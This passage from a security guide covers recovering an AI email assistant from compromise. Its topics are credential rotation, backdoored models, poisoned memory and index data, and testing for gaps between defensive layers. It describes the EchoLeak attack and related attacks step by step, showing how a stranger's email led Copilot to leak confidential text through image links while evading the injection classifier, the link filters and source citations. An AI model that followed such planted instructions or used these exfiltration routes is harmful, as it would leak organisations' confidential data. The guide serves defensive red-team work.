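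LiteLLM accepted the disruption in October. When its team suspected that attackers had taken over GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident about, which it temporarily made an owner. Jensen and Wang write that the company was revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including those it did not believe the attacker could have reached. This was sensible partly because LiteLLM's first theory of the break-in was wrong. If it had replaced only the tokens it first thought were stolen, the master key exposed in May might have stayed valid.

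Rotation also has to cover credentials that the attacker created. At a few of October's victims, the attacker listed the cloud account's users, roles and access keys. An attacker with enough rights could add a new key, which would still work after the company replaced every key in its inventory. The company should compare the keys that exist with the keys it expects, and delete any unexpected ones. Trivy's developers eventually invalidated all earlier credentials in a full reset, and admitted that they had not responded as effectively as they should have.

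### When the model or its memory is tainted

Rebuilding a server replaces its programs, but the new server may load the same tainted data. The company needs separate ways to restore the model's weights, any search index and any stored memories.

If the problem arrived with an update, the company can restore the sorting model from an earlier file whose hash it recorded. If the backdoor was in the first file the company downloaded, it has no clean version to restore and should switch to another model or to fixed rules. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor.

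A search index is a processed copy of documents that lets an assistant find relevant passages quickly. Deleting a malicious document from the document store may leave its text in the index, where the assistant can still find it. The company should delete the document, then rebuild the index from the remaining originals. If it restores an old index instead, it also has to check that the index matches the model that now searches it.

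Memories are harder to repair because one can lead to another. The company's assistant saves nothing from email, but it may remember how an employee likes reports written, and that memory could come from a stranger's text that the employee pasted in. A later session could read that memory and save a second one based on it. If the company records which session wrote each memory and everything that session had read, it can delete the first bad memory and every memory derived from it. Without those records, it has to restore a copy from before the first bad memory and lose every harmless memory saved since.

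To recover, the company needs a copy made before the instruction was planted. If the instruction stays inactive for four months and the company keeps copies for 30 days, every copy will contain it by the time it activates. Keeping one copy a month for a year costs little and would leave the company with a clean copy to restore.

Before restoring anything, the company should try to reproduce the failure on its test assistant, using the recorded prompt. If the test also passed before the rollback, a pass afterwards is little evidence that the rollback worked. Because a model's answers vary, the company has to repeat the test many times. If the failure appeared in one run in ten, there would be about a 4% chance of 30 clean runs even if the rollback had fixed nothing. The company should then rerun its usual behavioural tests, since an older model may be easier to deceive in other ways.

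With the hosted model, the company can only ask for an earlier version, and the provider may have withdrawn it. If so, the company should disable the assistant's tools, or keep the assistant off, until a newer version passes the tests.

A rollback doesn't undo what the tainted model did. The company can use its records of labels and tool calls to sort the affected mail again, correct any documents the assistant changed and find the people who received its messages. If one of those messages contained a password, the company adds that password to the list of credentials to replace.

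## Finding the gaps between layers and judging the whole

The company has tested most of its layers one at a time. For example, it has measured its filter's false alarms on its own mail and checked that an ordinary laptop can't reach the gateway. An attack can still succeed when every layer works as designed, because the designers of one layer may have assumed something false about the next. These gaps are easy to overlook, since different people usually build the two layers and each group tests only its own.

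### Five kinds of gap

Sometimes the programmers of two adjoining layers each assume that the other layer performs a check. For example, the assistant's application might pass on any recipient's address because its programmers expect the sending program to check it, while the sending program accepts any address that comes from the application.

Two layers can also interpret the same input differently. Many emails contain both a plain-text version and a formatted version. If the filter reads the plain text but the model receives the formatted version, the filter will miss any instruction that appears only in the formatted version.

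A safeguard may hold more privileges than it needs, or more than the system it protects. The Trivy scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials, so attackers gained far more by taking it over than they would have by getting malware past it.

One layer can leak what another protects. Encrypting the provider keys in the gateway's database achieves little if a log contains the same keys in plain text.

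A check may have no owner at either the supplier or its customer. Suppose the vendor of the company's document store adds a feature that fetches previews of linked web pages. The vendor expects customers to decide which links are safe, but the company doesn't know the feature exists.

### EchoLeak: one email past four safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chat messages, much as the company's assistant does. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could make Copilot leak a company's data by sending one email. Nobody had to open the email or click anything. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and it became public on 11 June as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

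The EchoLeak attack began when an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot's search put a stranger's email into the prompt beside confidential documents. The email's instructions led the model to put confidential text into an image's web address, and the employee's browser sent that text to the attacker when it fetched the image. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account of the safeguards they got past, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the same steps.

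| Safeguard | What it relied on | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for planted instructions | Planted instructions look like orders to an AI | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Code that removed outside links and images from answers | The code recognises every way of writing a link | It recognised the usual notation, but the chat window also understood a rarer one |
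| List of sites from which the browser could load images | A permitted site won't pass requests on to other sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched any address it received |
| References to the sources of an answer | The model names every source it used | The email told the model not to mention it |

The classifier is a probabilistic control, but ordinary code removed the links and enforced the list of sites. Those two controls are deterministic, so a mistake in either one makes it fail every time.

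Copilot also lacked an effective barrier between the stranger's email and the confidential documents in the same prompt. Ravia considers this the core problem and argues that an outside email should not be able to draw on internal data at all.

Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral describe the repair only in outline. Copilot now strips the rarer kind of link, and embedded images, from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers. Stripping links closes one route, while excluding outside messages would stop any attack that arrives in them, but Copilot's answers would then ignore what an organisation's own customers have written.

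According to Ravia, no customer setting could have prevented the attack. Customers could still have limited the damage with the labels that Microsoft (2025) describes. These control which files Copilot may use, and a file that Copilot never reads can't leak through it.

In the same July 2025 article, Microsoft says that it blocks known routes for stolen data with deterministic controls and looks for variants of each reported flaw. Researchers have since found more routes. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes a 2026 attack chain that relayed data through Bing's image search after the victim clicked a link. RBC-Ukraine's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам* explains that Microsoft made Copilot's output harmless only once an answer was complete. While the answer was being written, the browser briefly displayed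 the raw text, which gave it time to send the request carrying the data.

On 3 December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attack chains under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that one again used Bing as a relay, another had Copilot create documents containing web addresses that Microsoft's background systems then opened, and the third got data out of the sandbox where Copilot runs code. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

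Bing was already on the list of permitted image sites that Ravia published in 2025, along with more than two dozen other entries. A team reviewing such a list should check who owns each site and whether the site will fetch an address that someone else supplies.

The company's redesigned assistant has a similar weakness. Its reading session could send data out through a link or image in an answer, so the whole design depends on the code that removes links and images. A safer version would show no images and have the application build every link from document numbers in its own records, so that nothing the model writes could become a web address.

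### A filter that put keys in the logs

Safeguards can also leak data without an attacker. On 18 March 2026 LiteLLM reported a flaw in how its gateway logged the results of custom filters. The gateway keeps each request's headers, which can contain the caller's credentials, for use during the call. It also logs what each filter returns for administrators to review. If a filter returned the whole request instead of a short verdict, the gateway logged it without removing the headers.

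Plain-text keys could then appear in the spending logs, which some administrators can read, and in traces, which record the steps of a request for a monitoring system. The leak required a filter that returned too much, logging code that kept it all, and someone with access to the result. LiteLLM's incident report lists the duration as unknown and tells users to install version 1.82.3 or later, check any logs they kept and replace credentials that may have appeared there. Version 1.82.3 still contained the SQL injection flaw, so a company that updated only to that version would have fixed the leak but kept a more serious vulnerability.

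Braintrust, which sells monitoring for AI applications, had a similar problem in its code for recording LiteLLM requests. According to Braintrust's *litellm instrumentation may record provider credentials*, the repaired version records only fields known to be safe. This works better than deleting fields known to be secret, because unfamiliar fields stay out of the logs by default. Braintrust also warns that searching old traces for the usual field names can miss credentials stored under custom names.

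Masking credentials can also cause failures. In August LiteLLM began passing its records of failed requests through an existing program that masks credentials. The program was written for simple nested data, but each record pointed back to the list that contained it, so the copied data roughly doubled with every retry. Ten retries would multiply it by about 1,000. In September one customer's model provider kept failing while a database the gateway used was also unreachable. One process grew to 61 gigabytes of memory, and gateways crashed repeatedly. Both faults were needed to cause the outage, so a test that broke only one component at a time would have missed it.

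### A map of missing defences

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, looked for gaps across a whole research field. Chu searched four databases for work published between January 2021 and April 2026, found 1,634 records and kept 116 papers after removing duplicates and work that didn't fit. Chu then sorted the papers into a grid by the layer they concern and the time between planting an attack and the harm it does. A second grid sorts 15 classes of defence in the same way.

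| Layer | Same model call | Same session | Later session | No fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claimed | None | None | None |
| Reasoning and planning | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Memory | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Tools | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | None |
| Coordination between agents | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | None |
| Packages, model files and MCP servers | Claimed | Claimed | None | None |
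| Logging and accountability | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |

The last column covers hidden triggers, which may stay inactive for years, and slow changes in behaviour that have no single cause. Seven of the 28 cells have no defence.

"Claimed" means only that a class of defence is meant to work in that cell. Chu calls the map an upper bound, and some cells depend on a single weak measure. For example, human review is the only entry against tool attacks that take effect in a later session. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey covers either of the last two columns, so nobody can use them to compare defences there. Real attacks do cross sessions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes one from August 2026, since patched, that tampered with Copilot's persistent memory.

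"None" is also less certain than it looks. Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models would belong in the model's last cell, and Chu's list of recommended defences includes checks for dormant backdoors. One person did all the sorting, and the search left out most conference talks and vendors' advisories. Chu counts documented attacks in three of the empty cells, but the survey's grid of research has papers in six of them. Some of those papers may not be about attacks, but those on the model include several on backdoors, so three is probably too low.

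The map can help a company decide what to ask about its own stack, but it can't show the gaps between cells. EchoLeak, an injection by email that took effect immediately, belongs in the first cell of the "Tools" row, which has more classes of defence than any other cell.

### Testing the assistant as a whole

To find the gaps in its own system, the company needs a complete copy of the assistant with made-up mail and test credentials.

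1. **Trace one request.** Send the copy an email containing a unique, harmless phrase. Save the exact text that each component receives and passes on. At every handover, write down what the receiving component relies on and who checks it. If nobody can name the check, the team has found a gap.
2. **Trace one artefact.** Follow a LiteLLM image from its release page to the running container and record its hash at each stop. Then look for programs on the server that arrived by another route.
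3. **Tell the testers everything.** Give them the diagram, the filter's settings and the source code, and let them rewrite attacks that fail. Chu recommends reporting results for both fixed and adaptive attacks, along with the false-alarm rate.
4. **Switch off each layer in turn, then in pairs.** Repeat the attacks each time. Also make each layer crash or respond too slowly, because an application may carry on without a filter that doesn't answer.
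5. **Measure the reach.** Give the testers control of one component and have them list everything they can read or change from there.

The testers should cover every route to the same harm. Matsuoka describes three ways for a dormant instruction to reach many agents: inside a component before its release, later through memory or documents, and from one agent to another. Scanning model files can't block all three, so the company needs controls that together cover every route. Confidential text could leak from the assistant after a hostile email, a changed tool description or a takeover of the gateway. Each of these routes should still have at least one tested control when the filter is off.

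The results in this table are invented, but each is a plausible failure or success.

| Layer | What it relies on | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package checks | Every program enters through the build pipeline | Offer a harmless package from the wrong source | The pipeline rejects it, but a nightly test job installs it |
| Input filter | The filter and the model receive the same text | Compare the saved text on both sides | The filter never receives attachments |
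| Separate sessions | No draft enters a session that can send mail | Plant instructions to send mail, with the filter off | No mail sent in 400 attempts |
| Link and image removal | Approved sites don't pass requests on | Put a made-up secret in a link to each approved site | The document store's preview feature sends it out |
| Employee approval | Employees notice a wrong recipient | Give 20 volunteers one faulty draft among their normal work | 14 notice |
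| Gateway isolation | The gateway can reach only four destinations | Try other addresses from inside the container | All attempts fail |
| Logs | No record contains a credential | Send a decoy key through every component, then search all records | The key appears in the monitoring traces |
| Recovery | Someone can revoke every key | Hold a timed drill with 11 test keys | Staff revoke nine in 87 minutes; two have no owner |

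Most of the repairs are small. For example, the company can give the filter exactly the text that will enter the prompt and make the nightly job use the pipeline's approved packages.

Next, the team switches layers off. Suppose the testers have written 400 attacks, and an attack succeeds if a made-up secret leaves the test system.

| Switched off | Successful attacks out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
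| Input filter | 9 |
| Separate sessions | 70 |
| Link and image removal | 88 |
| Input filter and link removal | 130 |

The joint miss rate of the complete system is 6 in 400, or 1.5%. The filter stops 42 attacks that would otherwise get through when link removal has failed, but only three when all the other layers are working, which makes it look almost worthless in the second row. It lets through about two-thirds of the attacks in both cases, so its value depends on which other layers are working. The team has to test pairs of layers because two layers that stop exactly the same attacks would both look worthless if switched off one at a time. The eight layers in the first table make 28 pairs, a reasonable number for an automated test.

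Suppose all six remaining leaks used the document store's preview feature. The company changes how the application builds links, and the testers get another day to write new attacks. If all 400 attacks now fail, the result is good, but a test of this size can't rule out a true miss rate of around 0.75%.

The testers take over the gateway to measure how far an intruder could reach from it. Obsidian Security warns that if a gateway also connects to tools, an intruder can get the login tokens for those tools and for the agents' own accounts. The company kept its mail tokens in the application, so the testers should find only the gateway's own keys and passwords and the text passing through it. They can still forge a model response to make the reading session open more mail, and the contents will come back through the gateway in the next prompt. The limit of 100 messages per request therefore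 also restricts how much mail an intruder can collect this way, which its designers may not have considered.

### What a reviewer should accept

The best evidence for an auditor, a large customer or the company's own board is a test of the assembled system in the version now running. The test report should give the date, the number and types of attacks, what the testers knew, the false-alarm rate, and the failures they found before and after repair. If it lists no failures, the testers usually had too little time or information.

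Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks by whether it comes from a controlled experiment, an unmodified real system, a confirmed incident or conjecture. Demonstrating each step in a separate experiment doesn't prove that anyone has carried out the whole attack. Reviewers can apply the same rule to defences, since good reports on four separate layers don't show that the layers work together.

They should also look closely at tables that mark coverage with ticks. Reddy and Gujral include one that matches defences to the steps of EchoLeak, and they write that the ticks indicate full coverage "in our tests". Elsewhere they state that they ran no experiments, and they describe the table as theoretical in its caption. The table is a reasonable guide to what might help, but a hurried reader could mistake it for test results.

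For each rule the assistant must follow, Baracaldo suggests asking how exact the rule is and how firmly it is enforced. "Never send payroll files outside the company" is exact, so a reviewer should reject it if it exists only as a sentence in the prompt. A vague rule, such as one against flattering users, may have no firm enforcement available, in which case the reviewer should ask for its measured miss rate.

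Published standards help define the scope of a review. ETSI's baseline requirements, TS 104 223, set out 13 principles for the life of an AI system, from design to disposal. These include assessing threats, tracking components, securing supply chains, testing before release and monitoring the system in use. The specification recommends independent security testers but sets no maximum miss rate.

In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, adapted to AI, including for single agents and groups of agents. Reddy and Gujral link EchoLeak to several controls in the catalogue, such as least privilege, limits on information flow and protection of network boundaries. Chu criticises NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework for giving no way to measure attacks that unfold over several sessions.

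A checklist based on these documents can reveal a missing layer, such as a gateway that still accepts its default key, but it is much worse at finding gaps between layers. In early 2025, Copilot would have passed such a checklist for its injection classifier, link removal, list of permitted sites and source references, yet one email got past all four. A reviewer with only an afternoon will learn more by asking the team to switch off one layer on the test copy and watching what the next layer does.
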